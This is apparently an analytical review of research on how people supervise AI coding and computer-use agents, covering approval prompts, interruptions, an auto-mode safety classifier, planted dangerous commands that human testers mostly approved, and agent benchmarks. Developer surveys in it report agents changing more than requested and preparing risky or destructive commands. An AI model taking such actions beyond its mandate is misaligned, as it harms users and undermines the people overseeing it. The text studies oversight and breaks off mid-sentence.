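Other errors would make expertise look less valuable than it is. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, compares a chatbot that only writes code with agents that can also run and revise it. The agents removed almost all the failures where a script crashed or left out results, but only about half of those where it ran and returned a wrong value. A novice who can't recognise a wrong value may thank Claude and save the code, and the session could then be counted as a verified success, whereas an expert's objection to the same value would add to the evidence of failure.

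### What the controls remove

Anthropic adjusted for some differences between novices and experts by comparing sessions that matched on kind of work, subject, month, band of estimated value, and whether the person had a software occupation. The results therefore can't be due simply to novices spending more time on broken code, or to experts using the tool more in later months, when success rates were higher.

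Large differences remain within those groups. The value bands come from a model's estimate of what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace. Anthropic calls this estimate coarse, and two jobs with the same price can differ greatly in difficulty. Experts may also have more practice with Claude Code, choose a stronger Claude model or work on projects that already have good tests, and Anthropic lists none of these among the controls for its success rates. The controls also can't separate a person's knowledge from their effort. A tired specialist who types a vague request may be rated a novice, and the session may fail because the request was vague.

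Adjusting for value might even hide part of the benefit of expertise. If an accountant's precise instructions turn a simple script into a more valuable tool, comparing that tool only with other valuable tools leaves out the improvement.

Controls also can't correct a biased rating. If the model tends to mistake success for expertise, it will do so even among sessions with the same subject, month and value. It therefore matters how well Anthropic checked the classifiers. The check is good for simple facts. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes in the automatically recorded usage data. But there is no such record of what a person knows. In an appendix, Anthropic also compared the classifiers with a strong reference model, which agreed with them on the majority of sessions. A majority could be little more than half, and two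 models that agree may share the same bias. Anthropic did not treat human ratings as the correct answers, because the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns outside researchers about another weakness of this method. When Claude has to judge every conversation, it will do so even with almost no evidence. In a made-up example, Claude decides that someone dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. The appendix recommends allowing an answer such as "n/a". In the expertise study, the occupation classifier could leave a session unclassified, but Anthropic describes the expertise rating only as a five-point scale. A very short session may therefore be rated near the bottom because it contains few signs of knowledge, however much the person knows.

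Researchers can check such readings against the judgements of the people who did the work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this on a small scale in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). A model read transcripts and estimated how long the tasks would have taken without AI. The researcher then compared its answers with 34 human estimates, 26 of them by staff members judging their own sessions. On average, the model came within a factor of two to three of the human estimates, with occasional larger misses. Estimating time differs from rating expertise, but Claude Code users could likewise rate their knowledge of a subject before a session and report a month later whether the result had held up.

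Changes in the gap over time may be more informative than its size. Anthropic suggests that if the advantage of expertise shrinks, models may be starting to supply the judgement that people now bring. A constant bias would distort this trend less than it distorts any single figure. But a better model could succeed on more vague requests, and if success makes people look expert, that would also change who is rated a novice.

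Comparing the same person on familiar and unfamiliar tasks would remove differences in general ability and in practice with the tool, but the study averages only about 1.7 sessions per person, so most people in it can't provide much of a comparison. An experiment could test the effect of knowledge directly by briefing a random half of the participants on the subject before they start, then having specialists score the results without knowing who was briefed. If Claude also set the goal and the standard of success by itself for some of the same problems, the specialists could judge whether people's planning decisions were better than Claude's.

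## Stopping and correcting a coding agent

In its February 2026 study of why people interrupt Claude Code, Anthropic also examined how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

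### From approving each action to stepping in

Experienced users seem to trust the agent more, since they more often let it act without asking permission, yet they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's explanation is that they supervise it differently. At the time, Claude Code's default settings made it ask permission before each action. Users who read these requests can refuse a bad command before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Those who have switched the requests off have to watch the output and stop the agent when something looks wrong. Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

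That may be right, but the increase is small in absolute terms. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. When a turn is uninterrupted, the person may have watched and seen nothing wrong, or they may not have been watching.

The interruption rate could also rise without anyone paying closer attention, simply because turns get longer. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of stopping the agent in each minute of work. One-minute turns give an interruption rate of 5%, and turns of 1.84 minutes give

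$$1 - 0.95^{1.84} \approx 9\%.$$

Some of the increase may occur because an agent that no longer waits for permission can do more before it stops. New users can also stop the agent by refusing permission. If refusals don't count as interruptions, the figures understate how often new users step in.

The rise in automatic approval may also partly reflect how long people take to find the setting. Anthropic acknowledges that some users may have wanted fewer approval requests all along and changed the default settings once they knew the product.

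The people at the two ends of the curve also differ. The curve covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so a person needed about five sessions a day to reach 750. If these heavy users favoured automatic approval from their first week, the average would rise with the number of sessions even if nobody changed their habits. Comparing each person's early sessions with their own later ones would remove this problem.

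Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, and in the same data people interrupted more often on more complex tasks. Anthropic also looked at companies that build their own products on its models, and found some form of human involvement in 87% of the agent's individual actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical for any user when there are hundreds of steps.

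### How much approval catches

In August 2026, Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default on most of its individual and team plans, so new users no longer start with the same settings as earlier ones. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The change could help distinguish between the explanations above. If people who start with auto mode interrupt as often as the experienced users did, the absence of approval requests probably matters more than experience.

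Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. People evidently have more to say about what the agent should do than about each command it runs, which fits the earlier finding that they make most of the planning decisions. But the two rates don't measure how careful people are. If 97% of commands are harmless, approving 97% of them could be right, and a rejected plan may need only a small change.

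To measure directly how carefully people review permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. They refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

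Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have helped about as little as any human check in the evidence so far. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would have had to answer every request.

The testers may have been less careful than developers are with their own work, since they used a test environment where deleting a file did them no harm. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. But even if the true detection rate were two or three times higher, developers would still approve most dangerous commands. The experiment is stronger evidence for giving up step-by-step approval than for watching the agent's output and interrupting it, which it didn't test.

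In February, Anthropic had already advised against rules that require a person to approve every action, and proposed asking whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene effectively. The company benefits from fewer mandatory pauses, but its later experiment does support its advice against these rules. To test whether people can monitor and intervene effectively, someone would have to plant errors in an agent's work and count how many a watching user catches.

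### Reasons for stopping

The reasons for stopping are more informative than the rates, because they show what the agent lacked. In the February study, people and Claude stopped the work for rather different reasons:

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
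| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval or confirmation | 11% |

People most often stop the agent because they know something about the system that it doesn't, or see that it has got something wrong. Claude most often stops to ask the person to choose between several workable approaches, which is closer to a judgement call. Many of the other stops have little to do with judgement. A faster agent would prevent some of the 17%, and an agent that already had the right password wouldn't need to ask for it.

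Only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements, though one such change can matter more than many small corrections. The reasons listed in the table cover only 68% of interruptions, compared with 92% of Claude's stops.

As tasks get harder, people interrupt Claude more often and Claude stops to ask for clarification more often, but Claude's questions increase faster. On the hardest tasks, Claude asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic's text is inconsistent about how much more often. According to the summary, Claude's rate is more than twice the rate of human interruptions, but according to the detailed findings, it is more than twice Claude's own rate on the simplest tasks.

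Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of when it is unsure. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may affect the question count. The timing of questions also matters because Gulati and colleagues found that information about the goal is far more valuable early in a run than late.

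### Where developers step in

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour from the developers' side, based on a survey in August and September 2026 of 203 people who use coding agents. About 64% lived in the United States, half used agents every day, and 79% used Claude Code, often alongside other tools. The 203 responses remained after strict screening of 583 submissions, which removed 251 for suspiciously fast completion alone. The sample doesn't represent developers in general, and the answers are self-reported.

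Of those asked, 57% said that they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Their reasons mostly concerned what the agent was trying to do:

| Reason for intervening | Developers who chose it |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| Chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| Changed more than requested | 51% |
| Was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
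| Was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

These are percentages of developers, while Anthropic's are percentages of interruptions, so the 65% here doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 32%. A developer who has stopped one dangerous command and fifty misunderstandings would be counted once under each reason.

Danger may rank low partly because dangerous actions are rare. In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Other safeguards may also catch these actions first, since 63% of the surveyed developers require approval or a warning before risky actions. Stopping a command that would delete a customer database could still matter more than a year of corrections to overcomplicated code.

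Wu and colleagues also asked developers when they would like the agent to pause and check in, and compared the answers with their reasons for intervening. Developers tended to want check-ins where they had seen agents fail. Among those who had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to pause over ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others. Among those who had seen an agent change more than requested, 59% wanted a check-in when it departs from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. The gap was largest among those who had intervened over excessive time or spending, 63% of whom wanted a check-in when time or spending exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the others.

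The researchers tested 70 such pairs and found 14 significant associations, all positive. Some could arise because people who tick many boxes in one question may also tick many in the next, but most linked answers with related content. None of the 14 involved risky commands. Developers can reasonably use past failures to anticipate common problems, but they can't learn much from them about a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Many seem to allow for this, since 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code.

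Developers in the survey also rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities only 2%. This makes it more plausible that the February curve for Claude Code users partly reflects different kinds of people. However, neither factor explained the remaining 70%, and tasks within a single activity, such as testing, can vary in difficulty.

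Anthropic's idea that people replace approval with monitoring has less support. Developers who gave agents more autonomy looked less closely at the approval requests they still received, and they didn't use more safeguards to compensate. Perhaps they were watching the output instead, but Wu and colleagues leave that as a hypothesis for later studies. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were also nearly as likely as the others to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61% versus 67%).

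Watching an agent also takes attention, which the earlier calculation included. While 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This was somewhat more common among people who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks. Someone who is supposed to be watching three agents may therefore not be supervising any of them well.

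### Fewer interventions and better results

These frequencies show when people step in, but not how much each intervention helped. Researchers have measured that benefit for some web, desktop and design tasks.

The difference between how often people intervene and how much their interventions help matters when interpreting Anthropic's internal data. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. Anthropic cites this as evidence that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

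A better model would produce both changes by itself, by solving more of the hard tasks and giving people fewer reasons to step in, so the changes don't show that the staff had been getting in the way. The staff may also have learned to write clearer requests, which would move their contribution to the start of the session. The success rate concerns the hardest tasks, while the number of interventions is an average per session, so interventions could have dropped mostly on easy work.

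The remaining interventions might even be worth more in total. If each of the 5.4 interventions per session in August saved 10 minutes, together they saved 54 minutes. If the 3.3 in December dealt with harder problems and saved 20 minutes each, together they saved 66 minutes. These savings are invented, but they are consistent with the counts.

In an earlier study of the same workforce, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. By then, Claude Code completed about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from 10 six months earlier. New features had also grown from 14% to 37% of use, and design or planning from 1% to 10%. If this shift continued, the sessions in August and December involved different work.

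More than half of the staff said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work, and they generally kept high-level design and matters of taste for themselves. One security engineer described a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. In a count of interventions, stopping that solution would score the same as correcting a file name.

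Anthropic's staff are also unusual users, with early access to new tools and colleagues who build them. The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 is good evidence that this group stepped in less as the product improved, but it doesn't show which interventions they could have skipped without loss.

### Going back to the step that went wrong

The value of an intervention also depends on how much good work it preserves. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents for *From Watching to Steering*. They found that users often had to choose between letting a mistaken agent continue, which could spread the error, and starting again, which lost the steps that had gone well. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 37% of developers said they often restart sessions that have become too long or confused.

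Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace to offer a third option. It shows the agent's actions and their results as a branching diagram, with failed actions in red. The user can select any earlier step, add an instruction and have the agent continue from there on a new branch. The work before that step stays in place, and the abandoned branch remains visible for comparison.

One participant asked for a web application that suggests meals. After a useful discussion of its features, the agent built the whole application in a visual style he didn't want. He went back to the step before the building began and told the agent to settle the design with him first. It then asked him several questions about style and built a version that suited him better, without repeating the discussion of features. The equivalent in the sales investigation would be returning to stage 3 with the first two stages intact,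 as the earlier calculation assumed. An agent that had to start over would redo ten hours of work instead of eight.

VibeTrace is also designed to carry corrections over to later tasks. A language model compares the original and corrected branches and writes a "skill", a reusable instruction that the agent can load in similar tasks. The skill from the meal application was to confirm the visual design with the user before building, and the agent applied it in the participant's next project of the same kind.

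The evidence is strongest for the diagram. In a controlled study, 20 people answered ten questions about what an agent had done, where it had failed and why, half with VibeTrace's diagrams and half with ordinary text logs. With the diagrams, they got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the logs. Finding the wrong step faster and more reliably should raise $p_{\text{fix}}$, the chance that a check leads to a successful correction. But participants only answered questions about finished traces, so the study didn't measure whether they would have steered the agent to a better result. Eight expert users did steer agents through two tasks and gave the system an average usability score of 86 out of 100, but the researchers didn't compare their results with those from an ordinary interface.

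To test the reusable skills, Yan and colleagues let an agent learn from 30 coding tasks, then ran it five times on each of 20 others. The pass rate rose from 65% to 68%, or three more successes in 100 attempts, which is about the size of the variation between repeated runs. Average cost fell by 15.5%. An agent that learned from its own traces without feedback stayed at 65%.

The feedback in this test was automated. Whenever the benchmark's tests showed that a run had failed, the agent received the same general hint, to look harder for the root cause and make a minimal fix. A developer who knew the software could have given a much more specific correction, but would first have had to notice the failure without the benchmark's tests.

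## Intervention measured step by step in web, desktop and design work

Experiments with web and desktop agents come closer to measuring how much an intervention helps than counts of interventions do, because researchers can log every action or run the same task with and without a person's input. The gains are large when someone steps in, but in most of these experiments the person supplies a missing fact or skill with a program, which is only part of what people bring to open-ended work.

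### Why people took over from a web agent

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each complete 20 web tasks with an agent, and logged every action by the person and the agent. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000. Participants chose the other ten, mostly searches for information. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, highlighted each action in the browser before taking it, and the user could let it go ahead, pause it or take control. The researchers call the resulting 400 logs CowCorpus.

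People took a small share of the actions. An average run had 7.1 agent actions and 1.6 human ones on the shared tasks, and 6.1 and 0.9 on the participants' own tasks. The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human actions, about three times the total these averages imply. Participants could try a task up to three times and choose which run to submit, so the logs may leave out some of the messier runs.

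Guo and colleagues used participants' comments to identify three reasons people stepped in. First, the agent made errors, such as choosing a location filter before finishing the product search, or repeated a useless action until someone intervened. Second, it went against people's preferences, including some they had never stated. Someone who asked for toothpaste might think of naming a brand only after seeing the agent pick the wrong one. Third, some pages were too hard for the agent to operate because of drop-down menus, shifting layouts or tests meant to block bots. A few people also took control in advance to prevent mistakes they couldn't undo.

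Of these reasons, only preferences depend on something the user alone can know. A more capable agent would make fewer errors and handle more pages by itself. Guo and colleagues don't report how often each reason occurred, so CowCorpus can't show how many interventions would remain with such an agent.

The logs also record whether people gave control back. Guo and colleagues calculated a handback rate for each person:

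$$\text{handback rate} = \frac{\text{interventions after which the agent acts again}}{\text{all interventions}}.$$

If the sales manager takes over four times and the agent continues after three of them, her rate is 75%. The researchers combined this with how often each person stepped in, how much they did and how late in the task they did it. A clustering algorithm, set to find four groups, then sorted the participants into four styles:

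| Style | When the person steps in | Handback rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Almost never | Not applicable |
| Takeover | Rarely, usually late | Low |
| Hands-on | Often, fairly late | Medium |
| Collaborative | At selected points, earlier | High |

With only 20 participants, some of these groups must be very small. Anyone who makes the last click of a task also counts as having kept control, even if nothing was left to hand back, so stepping in late automatically lowers the handback rate. The paper doesn't compare how often the four styles led to success, so it doesn't show which works best.

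### Predicting when someone will step in

If an agent could predict when its user was about to intervene, it could ask at that moment and otherwise keep working. Guo and colleagues trained language models to make this prediction. Before each agent action, the model received the task history, the current page and the proposed action, and predicted whether the user would intervene.

Even after training, the models were poor at predicting when people would intervene. People had intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test. The best trained model predicted 16 interventions, 8 of them correctly, and missed the other 29. It classified 85.3% of the steps correctly, the same score as a rule that never predicts an intervention. The paper's headline improvement of 61.4 to 63.4% is relative to the untrained models, which classified 18 to 24% of steps correctly. One of those untrained models predicted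 an intervention at almost every step.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model with no special training for the task, was given two worked examples and time to reason. It caught 21 of the 37 interventions, 13 more than the trained model, but raised 74 false alarms, 66 more than the trained model. Gemini's behaviour is therefore preferable if missing an intervention is more than about five times as bad as asking a needless question. Horvitz built this kind of comparison into LookOut.

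Both models were also trained or tested on what people did, which may differ from what would have helped. If a user overlooked a mistake, CowCorpus records that step as needing no intervention.

Guo and colleagues then added a trained predictor to the web agent, so that the agent asked for input only when it predicted that the user would step in. Sixteen people rated this version on six questions, such as whether it matched their preferences and whether stepping in was worth the effort. Their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than the earlier ratings of the original agent.

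This compares the opinions of largely different groups of people. The researchers invited all 20 original participants back, but only four came, and the other 12 raters had never used the original agent. On two of the six questions, the newcomers' ratings apparently differed from the returning participants' at the usual 5% threshold. The study also didn't report whether people completed more tasks. Asked whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent, people rated the original 4.05 out of 7 on average and the new version 5.25, but these are impressions, and the study didn't time the same tasks done by hand.

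Even if the improvement is real, people may have liked the new agent because it asked for their attention much less often, rather than because it chose good moments to ask. With the original agent, users were expected to follow every step. A comparison with an agent that asked equally rarely but at random moments would have shown how much the prediction added.

### Taking over compared with waiting for a request

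*ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of 436 tasks in 13 professional programs, from Photoshop to AutoCAD, measured success with and without human help. This test used only VSCode, a code editor. Two AI models each worked under three conditions. In the first, the model worked alone. In the second, an expert watched and could take over at any point, fix the problem and hand control back. In the third, the expert acted only when the model asked for help.

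Basic tasks, such as changing the program's colour theme, needed a single function. Mid-level tasks, such as setting up everything required to develop a website, needed a series of steps.

| Model and tasks | Success alone | With takeover | With requests for help | Expert's working time per task (takeover / requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic | 55.6% | 100% | 55.6% | 16.0 s / 0 s |
| GPT-5, mid-level | 26.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% | 47.5 s / 2.7 s |
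| Qwen2.5-VL, basic | 38.9% | 100% | 38.9% | 20.8 s / 0 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, mid-level | 6.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% | 62.4 s / 2.6 s |

Expert takeover helped the weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL, most. Its success rate on mid-level tasks rose tenfold, and its average run shrank from 44.6 steps to 12.5. Takeover also narrowed the gap between the two models on these tasks from 20 percentage points to less than 7. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 15 mid-level tasks, in which case Qwen went from 1 success to 10 and GPT-5 from 4 to 11. Gains this large are unlikely to be luck, but their exact size is uncertain.

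Requests for help achieved little because the agents made so few. Neither model asked for help on any basic task, although GPT-5 failed 44% of them and Qwen failed 61%. On mid-level tasks, GPT-5 asked about once every three tasks and Qwen about once every five. Claude Code asks much more often as tasks get harder, so rarely asking for help is not a fixed trait of AI agents. The few requests may have used expert time more efficiently than takeover did. Each extra success took about 40 seconds of expert work with requests and about 100 seconds with takeover, but the first figure is based on one additional success per model.

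The agents also had little to ask about, because the benchmark's developers removed every task with ambiguous instructions so that each one would have a single valid result. An agent could ask for help with operating VSCode, but it rarely had reason to ask what the person wanted. The gain from takeover therefore measures an expert's skill in carrying out a known task, and provides almost no evidence about the value of deciding what the task should be.

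The table also does not show that takeover saves the expert any effort. Across the whole benchmark, experts working alone needed an average of 14.8 seconds for a basic task and 83.1 seconds for a mid-level one. If VSCode tasks are typical, an expert spent slightly longer rescuing an agent on a basic task than doing the whole task alone. On mid-level tasks the expert did save some work, but the expert and agent together still failed at least a quarter of the time on tasks that experts had already completed when building the benchmark. Takeover improved the agent's results, but the expert would probably have done better alone.

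These times also leave out time spent watching the agent, which belongs in the attention term of the expected-gain formula. In a separate test with Adobe Illustrator, Qwen took about 48 minutes on an average mid-level task, or more than 50 seconds per step. At that pace in VSCode, even a 12.5-step run would take about eleven minutes to watch. The problem was milder in CowCorpus, where people acted for an average of 24 seconds on the shared tasks and the agent worked for 93, so someone who watched throughout spent nearly two minutes on the task.

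Faster agents would take less time to watch, and both models in this test are well behind current ones. But more capable agents would also make fewer errors for the expert to catch. Watching makes most sense when a missed error would be serious, or when the expert can do other work and return at selected steps.

### Corrections, interruptions and unclear goals

In a takeover, the person does the difficult step, so a weak agent matters less. A spoken or written instruction helps only if the agent acts on it properly. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 152 desktop tasks that included messages from the user. Another AI model played the user and sent a scripted message after a set number of steps, or when the agent asked a question or reported that it had finished.

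The strongest agent, GPT-5.4, completed 27.6% of these tasks, and Kimi-K2.6 completed 25.7%. Both did best when the user gave concrete feedback on what to revise, worse when the user interrupted the work with a change, and worst when the goal was unclear and they had to ask about it.

Wang and colleagues attribute the first difference to how much the agent has to reconsider. A correction such as "make the title larger" requires one local change. When a user redirects the agent halfway through a video edit, it has to work out which finished steps to keep, which to undo and what to do next.

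The agents scored low on unclear goals because they failed to ask about them. Kimi-K2.6 was instructed to ask the user a precise question whenever an instruction was ambiguous or lacked details, and the simulated user was ready to answer. The agents usually committed to their first guess anyway. Unlike the tasks in *ProSoftArena*, these left out something the agent needed. It is therefore risky, at least with these models, to leave a goal open and assume the agent will ask about it.

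The ranking may partly reflect differences between the tasks, because each kind of message came with different tasks. Success also depended heavily on the software. GPT-5.4 completed none of the interactive tasks in 7 of the 13 software categories and more than 70% in two others. If the feedback tasks were concentrated in the easier programs, feedback would look easier for agents to use than it is. A fairer test would give agents the same tasks and vary only what the user says.

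### Changes of mind on the same tasks

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *When Users Change Their Mind*, with 165 tasks on five websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. They used an AI model to alter each request so that it should lead to the wrong result. The agent started on the altered request and, 60% of the way through, received a message that restored the original.

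There were three kinds of message. An addition supplied a missing detail, a revision corrected a wrong one, and a retraction removed a condition that the user no longer wanted. The sales manager might add that she meant only Europe, correct "second quarter" to "third quarter", or drop an earlier limit to new customers. For comparison, the same agent also worked from the altered request without ever receiving the message. The figures show success without the message and then with it:

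| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

(These percentages come from the paper's counts of outcomes. The appendix describes two of the outcome groups the wrong way round for revisions and retractions, so the table follows the reading that fits the main text.)

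Each model reached about the same level whatever kind of message it received, so the gain depended mainly on how badly it did without the message. An uncorrected error in the request ruined nearly every run, and a revision raised Opus's score by 52 points. Leaving an unwanted condition in place often did no harm, even though Zou and colleagues had meant every message to be essential, and a retraction raised the score by only 21 points. Someone with limited time to follow an agent should therefore correct wrong details first and worry less about unnecessary conditions.

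The table doesn't show how much the models lost by hearing the correct request late, because Zou and colleagues don't report how the agents performed when they had the full request from the start. Opus's result could mean that it handled the messages very well, if it would have scored 60% with the full request, or badly, if it would have scored 90%.

One of their examples shows how an agent can receive a message and still fail to use it. A user asked how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to Carnegie Mellon University, then added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent had already entered another starting point on the map and never replaced it, so it reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and calculated both routes again. An agent's acknowledgement is therefore weak evidence that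 it has used the new information. Checking the starting point on the map would have revealed the problem.

The timing of the message made less difference here than in the experiments by Gulati and colleagues, where information about the goal lost much of its value after the first tenth of some runs. Opus succeeded on 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and on 57% when it came at 80%, while Sonnet's success rate fell from 47% to 42%. Looking something up on a website usually leaves little to undo, and most agents that recovered did so within about ten actions.

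Zou and colleagues also conclude that weaker models perform worse when the message comes late. That is plausible, but their table shows identical results for Haiku and DeepSeek on every website at three of the four times tested. This looks like a copying error and leaves the conclusion with little support.

People often have more than one thing to change. In a further test, Zou and colleagues altered each request in several ways, then used up to three messages to restore the original. Opus succeeded on 5% of tasks with no message, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with all three. Mistral gained much less, rising from 3% to 14%, and DeepSeek did slightly worse after the third message than after the second.

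After the third message, Opus had all the information in the original request, but it scored 10 to 13 points lower than when a single message restored the request. The requests in this test also started further from the original, so the number of messages may not be the only cause. Still, a person who notices three small problems at about the same time would do well to send them together, though a wrong goal is better corrected right away.

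A message can also turn a success into a failure. When the message was a retraction, Opus failed 6 of the 50 tasks it had completed without the message, and Mistral failed 10 of its 21. Some of these losses are probably due to chance, since agents often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. Kimi-K2.6 completed 27.0% of a subset of the interactive tasks in *DeskCraft* with one attempt, and 38.8% at least once in six attempts.

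Real users would cause more losses than these, because every message from the simulated user was right and moved the request closer to what the user wanted. A manager who misremembers the quarter may "correct" an agent that had it right, and agents that are better at following instructions will adopt her mistake more reliably. The gains in the table therefore apply to people who know the missing fact, and should be smaller for people who are guessing.

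### Design work

*DeskCraft* includes drawing, video, audio and 3D programs, and agents needed much longer runs in several of these than in office software. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because an agent that has gone wrong there needs several more steps to recover. If so, by the earlier calculation, an early check would save more work in these programs. A person's judgement might also count for more in making a logo or a video, which has no single right answer, than in searching for flights. But *DeskCraft* could miss this benefit because it scores design tasks by inspecting the finished file for required properties, so a person could make a design far more attractive without raising the score.

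*ProSoftArena* has ten tasks that are more open-ended, such as designing a cartoon-style logo with a sun and a smile for a children's dental clinic. The agents worked on these alone, and their results were often incomplete or even shapeless, while human experts produced polished designs. The agents couldn't control the mouse finely enough to draw smooth curves, and they couldn't turn an idea such as "warm and inviting" into a series of concrete steps.

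Those two weaknesses call for different help. If the agent can't draw the curve, someone has to take over and draw it. If it can draw but doesn't know what would look warm, a designer can specify rounded letters and a yellow background and let it continue. Another experiment in *ProSoftArena* suggests that the value of this second kind of help depends on the agent's skill. The researchers gave three models short notes on the relevant formulas and structures before tasks in ChemDraw, a program for drawing molecules. All three improved, with larger gains on the mid-level tasks. Claude gained the most, while Qwen gained little, apparently because its main difficulty was operating the program.

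As agents get better at drawing and clicking, this kind of instruction should become more useful and takeover less necessary. But the notes contained facts that an expert could write down before the work began, and a client's taste is harder to supply in advance. People in CowCorpus discovered their preferences about something as simple as toothpaste only when they saw the agent's choice. Similarly, the VibeTrace user found out that he disliked the style of his meal application only when he saw the design.

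The simulated users in these benchmarks have a fixed goal from the start and reveal it on a set schedule, so they can't look at a draft and realise that they want something else. Real clients may reveal more when they see a rough sketch after a few minutes than when they answer a long list of questions at the beginning, and rejecting a sketch wastes much less work than rejecting a finished design.

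## Choosing the next step in research

A researcher may learn only days later that an experiment was a poor choice. There is usually nothing like the rough sketch that often lets a client see that a design is going the wrong way. Skill at choosing the next step is called research taste, and it includes judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to drop an approach. Several of the more detailed experiments on whether AI models have research taste come from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and they concern AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a stake in the answer, because they are handing more of that research to their own models.

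### Claude's suggestions at 129 detours

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test built from real Claude Code sessions between January and March of that year. In each session, an Anthropic researcher was working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that led the session astray before it got back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work before the detour and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step.

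The judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51% of the 129 moments (about 66), and the suggestion from Mythos Preview, the best model in April 2026, in 64% (about 83). Because there were so few moments, the 95% interval for Mythos Preview is wide, from about 56% to 72%.

Anthropic tested Claude at moments it chose because the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so a model could win by suggesting almost any sensible step that differed from the researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* made the test sound like a general comparison by reporting that Claude had "matched the human's judgment" 51% and later 64% of the time. The failures are perhaps more surprising than the wins, as Opus 4.5 failed to beat a known detour about half the time and Mythos Preview still failed in 36% of cases. Anthropic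 says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement. It uses the researchers' choices as a fixed yardstick for comparing one model with the next, and the test is much better suited to that.

A footnote gives the other half of the picture. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose that every step in a research session is either a detour or a strong move, and that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. If $d$ is the share of detours, the judge would prefer the model's step at a rate of

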